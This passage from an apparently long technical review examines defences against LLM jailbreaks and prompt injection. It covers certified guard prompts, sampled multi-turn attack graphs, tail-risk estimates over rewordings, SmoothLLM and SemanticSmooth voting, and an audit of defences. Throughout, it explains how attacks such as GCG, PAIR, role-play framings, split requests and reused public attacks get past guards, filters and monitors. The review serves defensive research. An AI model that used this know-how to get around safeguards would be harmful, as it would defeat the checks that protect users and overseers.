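| GPT-4o mini, CRISP | 2% / 58% | 11% / 86% | 20% / 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, CPS | none certified | none certified | 17% / 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, CRISP | 1% / 78% | 14% / 85% | 18% / 89% |

The unoptimised starting prompt missed 60% of the attacks with GPT-4o mini and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini, so both methods greatly improved the guard. Across two datasets, two guard models and three limits, CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings and CPS in eight. But where CPS found a prompt for GPT-4o mini at the 10% limit, that prompt was far more usable than CRISP's. A developer could reasonably run CPS first and use CRISP only if CPS returns nothing.

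Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 new random splits at each of two limits, 20% and 30%. CRISP certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 guards stayed within the limit on their test data. This is a useful check on the mathematics and the code, but it doesn't test whether future attacks will resemble BIPIA, because a random split makes the certification and test attacks alike.

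### A developer who adapts and an attacker who adapts

In CRISP's proof, "adaptive" describes a developer who chooses the next system prompt based on earlier certificates. The prompts differ between branches of the tree, but every branch uses the same independently drawn certification attacks. The proof does not cover an attacker who studies the finished guard and then writes new attacks, because that changes the distribution of attacks.

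For example, the pass mark allows up to 67 misses among those 903 attacks. BIPIA is public, so someone could submit its attacks one after another, find the ones that work, and reuse them indefinitely while the certificate remained correct.

Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate does not cover adaptive attackers or any change in the mix of attacks. It also assumes that the certification examples are drawn independently from the calibration distribution and that the guard gives a deterministic yes-or-no answer.

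A guard can miss a much larger share of attacks when the mix of attacks changes, even if none of them is new. One of the paper's datasets concerns answers that leak a confidential system prompt. A testing tool generated part of it, and roughly 44% of that part came from attempts to extract the prompt, 41% from attempts to hijack the model and 15% from attempts to override its instructions. Suppose a guard missed 5% of the first two kinds and 60% of the third. Its missed-attack rate would be about 13% for this mix, well within the 30% limit that the paper uses for the task, but 60% against an attacker who only tried overrides.

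The certificate does not cover the repeated-query test by Jawad and colleagues, which used only 30 attacks from the BIPIA test split. For each attack, the researchers prepared variants that changed its characters, wording and placement but kept its purpose, and they tested every guard on the same variants. After 100 tries, two of the 30 attacks (7%) had got past the certified guard, while 24 (80%) had got past each of two uncertified guards. The difference is large, but with two failures in 30, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the certified guard's failure rate is about 20%.

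A tester could turn this test into a certificate by treating each run of 100 tries as one trial, which fails if any try succeeds. The runs are independent if the starting attacks are, so the usual bound applies to the number of failed runs. If the same share of all 294 test attacks had succeeded (about 20), the 95% bound for this attacker would be just under 10%.

The same approach works for an attack program that adjusts its texts to the guard's responses, provided the tester runs the whole program afresh for each starting attack. The bound then covers adaptation by that program, with the number of tries it was allowed in the test. It does not cover a better program or a person, but it would be far more useful than a bound on single tries to a developer worried about a particular published attack tool.

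### Conversations drawn from a graph

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, bound the probability that a model gives a catastrophic response somewhere in such a conversation. They argue that tests with fixed sequences of attack prompts provide no statistical guarantee and cannot cover the huge number of possible conversations.

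*Lumos* explains one of their designs in detail and reproduces it in its own specification language. The tester collects harm-seeking questions and makes each one a node in a graph. An edge joins two questions whose meanings are closely related according to a standard measure of text similarity. The tester then picks a random path through the graph that visits no question twice, and asks the model the questions in that order. The model sees the whole preceding conversation at every turn. The conversation counts as a failure if any answer is harmful.

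The unit of sampling is therefore a path, and the bound applies to the share of random paths that lead to a harmful answer. The tester draws many paths independently, counts the failures and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval. Individual answers are not independent trials, because each answer depends on the earlier ones in the same conversation.

The lower end of the interval is much more useful than the upper end for judging the risk from an attacker. Wang and colleagues found certified lower bounds as high as 70% for the worst model. An attacker who can ask the same questions can draw paths as the tester did, and will succeed at least that often, subject to the stated confidence. A cleverer attacker can do better, and can even exceed the upper end. Sampled certificates can therefore prove that a model is unsafe against adaptive attackers, but not that it is safe.

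A low upper bound would also allow many harmful conversations in the graph. A graph of 50 questions with ten neighbours each has up to 50 × 10 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 364,500 paths of five questions. If all were equally likely, a 1% upper bound would still allow about 3,600 harmful ones.

The graph also excludes rewordings of a question, because each node has only one wording. Every question is a harmful request, so no conversation starts on a harmless subject and turns harmful later. The similarity measure determines which changes of subject can occur, and a stricter cut-off removes some of them. In the path design, the next question doesn't depend on the model's last answer, whereas a person would follow up on a partial answer. A developer could add nodes and edges to cover any of these cases, but the certificate would then apply to a different distribution.

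*Lumos* makes such changes easier. A tester writes a short program that builds the graph, assigns weights to its parts and turns each random selection into a prompt. The language draws the independent samples that the statistics require. The weights matter as much as the graph, because two testers who used the same questions but different weights would measure different failure rates. Because the program records the weights, readers can at least see what the certificate covers, which is not possible with many published robustness figures.

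The language also applies beyond conversations. One test used it to generate driving scenes and query Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, about what a car should do. For right turns in the rain, the model gave a safe answer with a probability of at most 10%. In another test, Qwen-3 (4B) revealed private email information with a probability of at least 24% under a distribution of adversarial prompts. The sampled failures also serve as debugging examples. In one, LLaVA advised the car to drive ahead despite a dangerously close road barrier.

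For the driving scenes, an average over random cases is close to what a developer needs, because weather conditions are not selected to fool the model. The main question is whether the generated scenes resemble real roads.

*Lumos* argues that because isolated failures are inevitable in such immense input spaces, black-box statistical certification gives the strongest attainable guarantee for real deployments. That may be right for a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs. But the argument is a reason to accept a weaker guarantee, and an attacker can still search for the isolated failures.

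### What an average over rewordings hides

A single paraphrase engine can produce wordings with very different failure rates, and a bound on the average rate does not show the difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the failure rate of each wording separately. They started from 313 harmful queries in the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak added, and prompted Grok-3 for 25 ordinary rewordings of each. Grok-3 refused to reword four queries related to biosecurity, which left 309.

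Some of the failure rates were far too small to measure by plain repetition. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. They altered the target model's internal activations so that it refused less often, sampled answers from this altered version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ).

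Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(yᵢ) is 1 if a judge model rates answer yᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise. The answer's probability is p(yᵢ) under the original model and q(yᵢ) under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The researchers can calculate the ratio p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) because they have both models' parameters, but a tester can't calculate the corresponding ratio for human attackers this way.

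The estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude between rewordings of the same query. For one query to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated risk was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For another query, it rose from zero to 14%.

Suppose the other 24 rewordings in the second case never failed. A tester who drew from the 25 at random would measure an average failure rate of about 0.56%, which satisfies a 1% guarantee, and would see no failures in 300 draws about 19% of the time. But a person who found the one bad wording by chance, or got it from someone else, would receive a harmful answer about once in seven tries.

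Angell and colleagues then checked the worst rewordings by sampling from the unaltered models. For each of 100 queries, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its worst rewording. The table shows the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer. The last column comes from a separate test that drew 10,000 answers to each of the 313 original queries.

| Model | Original, 100 answers | Worst rewording, 100 answers | Original, 10,000 answers |
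|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% | 63.9% |

These percentages count queries, so they are not the chance that a single try succeeds, which can be far lower.

The "worst" rewording for each model and query is the one with the highest importance-sampling estimate among the 25. The 100 answers in the table came after this selection, so it did not simply pick rewordings that happened to score high in the same test. But the comparison is between one unselected wording and the worst of 25, so it measures how much an attacker gains by choosing among rewordings. It does not show that rewording a harmful query usually makes the answer less safe.

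Choosing the worst rewording also took 12,500 sampled answers per query, 500 for each of 25 rewordings, which is more than the 10,000 in the last column. It required the model's parameters as well, to construct the altered version. Anyone who later reuses the chosen wording can take fewer samples. For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, 100 tries with the worst rewording exposed about as large a share of queries as 10,000 tries with the original, although the two sets of queries differ.

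Selection may also have favoured rewordings that changed the request. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent in meaning, but in one of their examples the original user admits to wanting to trick a shop into a refund, and the rewording omits this intent. A model might reasonably help more with the second version. Checking the meaning of only the selected rewordings would show how much of the increase comes from such changes. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the size of the increase may differ in newer systems.

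The detailed estimates can support a better forecast than an average does. If F(τ) is the share of wordings with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independently drawn wordings has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst risks in the remaining 70% well. They split the rewordings at random, so most queries probably had versions in both parts, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new queries. The forecast also assumes that future wordings come from Grok-3 with the same instructions.

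Rewording also affects dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 of these requests. GPT-5.4 wrote four paraphrases of each request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to all five versions. Averaged over the models, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the answers were mixed for 25%.

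Pooling the answers into a single unsafe rate would lose most of this detail. A mixed set has between one and four unsafe answers out of five, so the overall unsafe rate must be between 26% and 42%. A developer could not tell from that rate alone that a fifth of the requests failed in every phrasing and a quarter failed in only some, and these two groups need different repairs.

It is harder to say how much of the mixing comes from the wording. Uppaal and colleagues ran the models behind commercial interfaces at their default temperature, so the same phrasing could have received a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. If every phrasing of a request had the same 10% chance of an unsafe answer, 41% of such sets would still be mixed. Grader errors would add to this. The grader's ratings differed most from human ratings on dual-use requests, and tended to put the harm as less severe.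 Drawing many answers to each phrasing, as Angell and colleagues did, would separate the effect of wording from chance variation between samples.

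## Voting over altered copies of a prompt

A developer can also build random alterations into the system. In a defence called smoothing, the system makes several randomly altered copies of each prompt, runs the model on all of them and decides by a vote whether to refuse. An attacker still chooses the prompt but no longer controls the exact text that reaches the model. Smoothing could therefore stop an attacker who has found a text that makes the model fail, as long as most of the altered copies don't also make it fail.

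### Random character changes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to jailbreaks. It mainly targeted GCG, an automated search for gibberish strings like those Jain and colleagues appended to harmful requests. These strings are so fragile that changing a tenth of their characters at random could bring the attack success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM takes a prompt of m characters and makes N copies. In each copy it picks a share q of the characters at random, M = ⌊qm⌋, and replaces them with random ones. It picks from the whole prompt because the position of any attack string is unknown, and there may not be one. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half the answers are harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a harmless one, so a tie counts as a successful defence.

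The guarantee needs an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call an attack string k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change, and works whenever fewer do. Let α be the chance that a single copy resists the attack. Under the assumption, α is the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of the attack string, which elementary combinatorics gives. The copies are independent, so the chance that the whole defence succeeds is

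Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1−α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ.

For N = 10 the sum starts at 5. The table shows the result for three values of α.

| Chance that one copy resists (α) | Success with 10 copies | Success with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 58.8% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 4.8% |

Voting amplifies whatever most of the copies do. If α, the chance that an altered copy resists the attack, is 80%, a vote over ten copies almost eliminates the risk. If α is 30%, the same vote resists the attack only half as often as a single altered copy would, and adding copies makes the defence worse.

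SmoothLLM's success rate depends on how many character changes the attack can survive. Robey and colleagues illustrate their formula with 168-character prompts, including a 95-character attack string, and an alphabet of 100 characters. When the share of characters replaced (q) is 5%, SmoothLLM changes eight characters per copy. If changing two characters of the attack string is enough to break the attack (k = 2), the chance that a given copy breaks it (α) is about 99%, and the defence practically always succeeds. If it takes eight changes (k = 8), α falls below 1% and the defence practically always fails. Doubling q to 10% raises α for the second attack to about 78% and the defence's success rate to 99%. But a developer who has seen only the first attack has no reason to double q, and the formula can't supply k for an attack that nobody has measured.

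Robey and colleagues describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption, and their results for GCG fit it fairly well. With more than six copies and random replacements, the attack success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Even with two copies, at q = 10%, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%, respectively.

SmoothLLM was much weaker against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. PAIR's prompts are fluent, so changing a few letters often leaves them readable. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

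Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM does not provide, so they optimised attack strings against a similar defence that does and tested them on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ordinary attack strings. This is some evidence of robustness, but an attacker could also search without gradients by using the defended system's answers.

The defence calls the model once for each of the N copies and makes ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% of characters changed lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden still falls on the attacker, because GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string while SmoothLLM makes at most about 20 per prompt. This comparison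 is too favourable to the defence, because an attacker can generate a string once and reuse it, whereas the developer has to run the extra copies for every prompt from every user.

### Replacing a sharp threshold with a measured curve

Real attacks don't stop working at exactly k changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, took 500 harmful requests, generated attack prompts with GCG and PAIR, and measured how often they worked on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna as more characters changed. The attack success rate fell gradually and then levelled off above zero. They fitted the curve

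ASR(i) = a·e^(−bi) + c,

where i is the number of changed characters. The part of the success rate that the changes can remove is a, the speed at which they remove it is b, and the part that remains after any number of changes is c.

For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, a is 0.292, b is 0.376 and c is 0.013. When the changed characters form one continuous block, a is 0.165, b is 0.112 and c is 0.043, because a block can miss the characters that matter. PAIR generally has a smaller b and a larger c than GCG, so its success rate falls more slowly and levels off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute the difference to GCG depending on a precise sequence of characters, while PAIR depends on the meaning of the prompt, which survives a few misspellings.

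Their certificate replaces k-instability with a weaker assumption. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, a copy still produces a harmful answer with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero removes the allowance for copies that still succeed. The chance that one copy resists the attack is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[at least k characters of the string change],

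and this value goes into the same binomial sum as before. A tighter version also gives credit for copies with fewer than k changes, using the fitted curve.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time against GCG on Llama 2, and accepts ε = 5%. The curve of attack success under scattered replacements drops below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters per copy. At least six of those 24 fall within the attack string 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 92.9%. They suggest using ten copies, which by the formula would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, though two would be enough to reach 99.5%.

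The same target cannot be reached with continuous blocks, because their curve drops below 5% only at 28 changes and a block in this example is 24 characters long. No number of changes would allow an ε below 4.3%, because the curve flattens out at that level. This is useful for a developer to know before deployment, and they could not have learned it from the original k-unstable certificate.

However, the definition applies to each attack string separately, whereas the fitted curve is an average over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the other 95% always break. The average success rate after six changes is then 5%, as in the worked case. The formula still puts the defence's chance of stopping an attack above 99.99%, but the defence stops only 95% of the strings, and an attacker with one of the other 5% succeeds every time. Measuring each string's success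 rate over many random alterations would reveal such cases.

The average may also include attack prompts that never worked. The curve for GCG with scattered replacements, extended back to zero changes, gives a success rate of only 30.5%. If that is right, about 70% of the prompts failed on the unaltered model, and they lower the average at every later point. About 14% of the prompts that originally worked would survive six changes, nearly three times the chosen ε. The formula would still give 99.8% with ten copies, but again only if each of these prompts has the same 14% chance of surviving.

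The certificate is more realistic than its predecessor because it accounts for attacks that survive alteration. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a, b and c separately for each combination of model, attack and type of alteration, and warn that the curves may not generalise. A third attack method would need its own measurements. If its success rate never fell below 60%, α would be at most 40%, and a vote over ten copies would stop it at most 37% of the time. The curves for GCG and PAIR do not rule out such an attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the altered copies within a single run of the defence.

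### Voting over rewrites

Changing characters at random has little effect on fluent jailbreak prompts and damages ordinary prompts, so SemanticSmooth changes the wording. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs into the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting as a structured document. The model under attack rewrites the prompt on instruction, and its random sampling makes each copy different. It then answers the copies, GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer complies or refuses, and the majority judgement determines the outcome.

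A small neural network, the selector, chooses which kinds of rewrite to use for each prompt. Training rewarded it when the language model refused a rewritten attack or correctly answered a rewritten harmless prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) report that the selector learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks, and light corrections for ordinary prompts. Summarising can remove the fictional setting that makes a jailbreak work, while correcting the spelling barely changes an ordinary question.

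The table below shows the published attack success rates for Vicuna, in per cent. PromptRS is an attack that improves prompts by random search, and StrongReject and DAN are collections of hand-written jailbreaks. The last column measures ordinary usefulness as the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PromptRS | StrongReject | DAN | Usefulness |
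|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 36.7 | 42.7 | 86.9 |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 22.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM, random replacements | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 58.7 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 15.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 33.3 | 19.3 | 76.0 |
| Vote, rewrites chosen at random | 8.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 68.2 |
| Vote, rewrites chosen by the selector | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 84.4 |

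The full defence did much better than SmoothLLM on every attack except GCG, and kept nearly all of the model's usefulness. On GPT-3.5 it reduced the success rate of PAIR from 76.0% to 6.7% and that of PromptRS from 85.3% to 5.3%. Most of the advantage seems to come from the selector. Against PAIR, a vote over paraphrases alone did about as well as a single paraphrase by another model with no vote. A fluent attack that survives one faithful paraphrase will probably survive most of them, and a vote can't correct an error that most copies share.

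In the 2024 version, the selector was trained on GCG and PAIR attacks and harmless instructions. The results for those two methods therefore show how the defence handles new prompts from familiar attacks. The reductions for PromptRS and the hand-written jailbreaks are better evidence that it generalises.

All the figures in the table are for attacks that Ji and colleagues generated against the undefended model and then submitted to the defended one. In the 2024 version, they also attacked the defended system directly, using 50 harmful requests. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 76% to 34%, and that of AutoDAN, which refines hand-written jailbreaks by a process resembling natural selection, fell from 90% to 42%. For attacks prepared in advance, the success rates in the same version fell from 100% to 20% for PAIR and from 100% to 26% for AutoDAN. The defence therefore stopped 74% to 80%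 of the prepared attacks, but it reduced the success rate of attackers who could adjust to it by only a little over half. That is still a substantial benefit on these models, but a failure rate of 34% or 42% is far too high for a developer to rely on the defence.

Ji and colleagues also found that paraphrasing often preserves part of an attack. They asked Vicuna to paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. In 17 cases the gibberish disappeared, and in the other 83 it became a readable instruction, such as a request to answer as a poem, as computer code or in a cheerful tone. In a separate test, people saw the model's answer to an original GCG prompt alongside two paraphrased prompts, and picked the matching one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gibberish evidently had a meaning for the model, and the paraphrases kept much of it. The paraphrase vote still reduced GCG's success on Vicuna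 to about 12% in that version of the paper, but deletion of the gibberish can't fully explain why the attacks failed.

### Why paraphrases are hard to certify

SemanticSmooth comes with no theorem. To see what one would require, let h(z) be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to the text z. If the paraphrase engine rewrites x, the chance of a harmful answer to one random copy is the smoothed score

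g(x) = Σ K(z|x) · h(z),

where the sum runs over all texts z. This is the failure probability that a paraphrase test bounds for x, but an attacker will submit some other text, x′. The difference between the two scores is

g(x′) − g(x) = Σ [K(z|x′) − K(z|x)] · h(z).

Some terms of this sum are positive and some negative. Dropping the negative ones can only increase it. So can replacing h(z) by 1 in the rest, because h(z) is a probability. What remains is the amount by which one event, "the copy is a text that x′ produces more often than x does", is more likely under x′. No event differs more than this, so the remaining sum equals the total variation distance that earlier served to compare attack distributions. The same argument works with x and x′ exchanged, which gives

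|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ TV(K(·|x), K(·|x′)).

For example, suppose an engine summarises prompts as one of three sentences, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for x, and 40%, 30% and 30% for x′. The distance between the two distributions is 10 percentage points. If a copy of x leads to a harmful answer at most 1% of the time, a copy of x′ does so at most 11% of the time. A vote over ten independent copies of x′ would then return a harmful answer at most about once in 4,000 tries.

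The inequality holds no matter how the attacker found x′. If a developer could prove that the distance from x was at most 10 points for every text in a threat set, testing x alone would give a worst-case guarantee for the whole set. For some kinds of random noise, a developer can use the number of edits to calculate this distance, but no useful bound over all attack texts seems to be known for a neural paraphraser.

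One obstacle is that an attacker can manipulate the paraphraser, as Jain and colleagues did when they made theirs return an attack string unchanged. If a paraphraser reliably returns the attack string when given x′ but almost never produces it from x, the distance between its output distributions for the two prompts is close to 1. The inequality then guarantees only that g(x′) is at most about g(x) + 1, which is true of any probability.

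A tester who knows the engine's token probabilities can estimate the distance for two particular texts, x and x′. The tester draws rewordings z of x′, calculates 1 − K(z|x)/K(z|x′) for each, counts negative values as zero, and takes the average. With 300 independent draws, adding about 7 percentage points to the average gives a 95% upper bound on the distance. But a tester who already has x′ can run the defended system on it. The inequality is useful only if the bound covers many untested texts, and an attacker will look for the one with the largest distance.

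Faithful paraphrasing makes the problem worse. Suppose x is a plain harmful request and x′ is a story in which a character makes the same request. A faithful engine turns x into plain requests and x′ into stories, so the two sets of copies hardly overlap and the distance is again close to 1. To make the distance small, the engine would have to discard the story. It would also have to keep the request, because an engine that turned every prompt into the same sentence would have a distance of zero but be useless. A summariser sometimes discards the story and keeps the request, which may explain why summaries did so well in the experiments, but a certificate would need proof that it does so for every story.

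### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of jailbreak defences, tested SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and four other defences on semantic attacks, which are fluent prompts whose harmful effect lies in their meaning or framing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 100 single-message jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and added some of their own. They ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For each defence, they wrote down the assumption it depends on and predicted what the results would look like if semantic attacks violated it. They say they fixed these predictions before inspecting the data.

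For SmoothLLM, they predicted that α would be close to zero for prompts that work, because the attack is spread over the whole text and changing some letters doesn't alter the meaning of a role-play scenario. The vote would then give the same result as the undefended model. For SemanticSmooth, they predicted that every rewrite would keep the harmful intent. In both cases, the attack success rate should be at least as high as it is without a defense.

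SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of characters replaced, and SemanticSmooth used seven rewrites. Erase-and-Check deletes different lengths of text from the end of a prompt and blocks the prompt if a safety filter flags any shortened version. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the words, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven reconstructions. The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

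| Model | None | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 43 | 28 | 52 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24 | 38 | 32 | 20 | 36 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 11 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
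| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 16.00 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 11.53 |

The mean failure rates with SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth are higher than the undefended mean, as predicted, but neither difference is statistically significant. The undefended models failed in 80 of 600 conversations, those with SmoothLLM in 91 of 600, and those with SemanticSmooth in 192 of 1,200. A two-proportion test comparing SemanticSmooth with no defence gives z = 1.5, and a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time. For SmoothLLM, z is 0.9. The audit therefore found no measurable benefit from either defence, but it did not show that they do harm.

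Four of the six models refused everything without a defence, so no defence could have improved them, and including them in the mean shrinks any benefit to a third of its size. On Granite and Phi-4 together, the attack success rate was 40% without a defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47.3% with SemanticSmooth. Rough 95% intervals for the change run from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 13 for SmoothLLM, and from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 16 for SemanticSmooth. These intervals treat all conversations as independent, although the same prompts recur. Even so, they make a large benefit unlikely for these prompts on these two models. Two models are a small sample, but their results are better evidence than the six-model mean.

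The strongest evidence of harm is the rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, with a p-value of about 0.03. The researchers suggest that random characters disturb the surface features that trigger the model's refusals but leave the attack's meaning intact. They could be right, and they propose testing whether more noise widens the gap. But they made 30 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and one or two would reach this level by chance if none of the defences had any effect. Voting could also contribute to the rise. If a prompt obtains a harmful answer 70% of the time, a vote over ten copies lets it through 85% of the time even if the noise changes nothing.

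Some of the other increases can't be effects of the defence. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter only block prompts, so they can't make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek-R1 went from 0 to 11 successful attacks in 100 under Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4 from 0 to 5 under the perplexity filter. By the same test, the change for DeepSeek-R1 is statistically stronger than the rise on Phi-4. Random variation in the answers, errors by the judge model or some difference between the test runs must have caused it. *Breaking the Assumptions* counts these cases as ones where a defence made a model less safe, but they are better read as a sign of how much the measurements vary for other reasons. Repeating the undefended test several times would have shown how large a change has to be to stand out from that variation.

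Erase-and-Check had a mean attack success rate of 13.16% whether it could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 40, 118 or 198 tokens on average). For every prompt, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. The defence's guarantee covers a harmful request followed by a short attack string, where deleting the string exposes the request. The unchanged success rate fits the prediction that semantic attacks have no such string to delete. In 283 of 1,800 records all the shortened versions were unsafe, yet the paper counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. This is puzzling, because a defence that blocks a prompt when any version is unsafe should have stopped all 283.

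The largest improvement came from Self-Denoised Smoothing, which halved the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%. This drop is significant even after correcting for 30 comparisons. On Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%, which is not significant. About 7% of the runs with this defence ended in errors. The researchers conclude that the defence adds noise and doesn't protect, since the model tends to rebuild a role-play prompt from its remaining words. That conclusion seems too harsh for Granite, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

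The audit's SemanticSmooth results are hard to reconcile with those of Ji and colleagues, who also tested hand-written jailbreaks and saw success rates on Vicuna fall by about three-quarters. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, and the selector may be another reason for the discrepancy. The audit describes its configuration as seven meaning-preserving copies and does not specify whether a trained selector chose them. On Vicuna, the two sets of hand-written jailbreaks succeeded about 22% of the time when the rewrites were chosen at random, but only 8% and 10% of the time with the selector. Testing the full defence on Granite and Phi-4, with the selector trained for those models, would show whether the published benefit extends to them.

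None of the attackers in the audit knew which defence was in place or adapted to it, which makes the lack of benefit more worrying.

The sixth defence was a monitor that reads a conversation after each message and raises an alarm when evidence of harm accumulates. The researchers tested it on 6,000 conversations in which the attacker split a harmful request over four messages. The attacker succeeded in 42.1% of them, with rates ranging from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every attack sent as a single message. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms didn't help identify which attacks had worked. The original design doesn't specify how to add up the evidence, so the researchers used their own rule, and a different one might do better. The results show that refusing single-message attacks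 doesn't protect a model against requests spread over several messages. Because the researchers ran no split attacks without the monitor, it is unclear whether the monitor reduced the attacker's success.

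## Guard classifiers trained or verified on generated paraphrases

A developer can also train a guard to give every rewording of a text the same label. Training changes the guard's parameters, whereas Jawad and colleagues changed only its instructions. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos trained six open guards this way. Each guard scores a chat model's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and labels it safe if the score is at least 0.5. Before this training, small changes in wording could change the label. In one example, two polite refusals scored 0.98 and 0.41, so the guard labelled the second unsafe.

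### Building the paraphrase sets

Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech detection dataset. The same model then reworded each answer several times, with an instruction to keep the meaning and tone, and judged whether each rewording still meant the same as the original. The researchers discarded the rewordings it rejected.

Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, and it accepted 57% of all the close pairs. When only acceptances made with at least 98% confidence were counted, 92% of the accepted pairs were close, but the judge found fewer than 7% of the close pairs. The judge's acceptances were probably more reliable in use than the 64% suggests, because three-quarters of the test pairs differed in meaning and most rewordings presumably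 don't. The judge wrongly accepted about 10% of the differing pairs. If 80% of Qwen's rewordings were faithful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the accepted rewordings would be faithful.

An unfaithful rewording usually differs only slightly from its original, so it is harder to catch than an unrelated sentence. One of the paper's examples rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. A guard trained to score the two sentences in such a pair alike learns to ignore a real difference in meaning.

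### Training towards a shared score

For each set of n wordings with scores p₁ to pₙ, the training procedure calculates one target score, p̂. It then adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance from the target:

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The training target is computed from the guard's own scores, so nobody has to label the answers. The mean, the obvious choice of target, can contradict most of the guard's own labels. If five wordings of one answer score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95, their mean is 0.55, so training would push the guard to label all five safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe.

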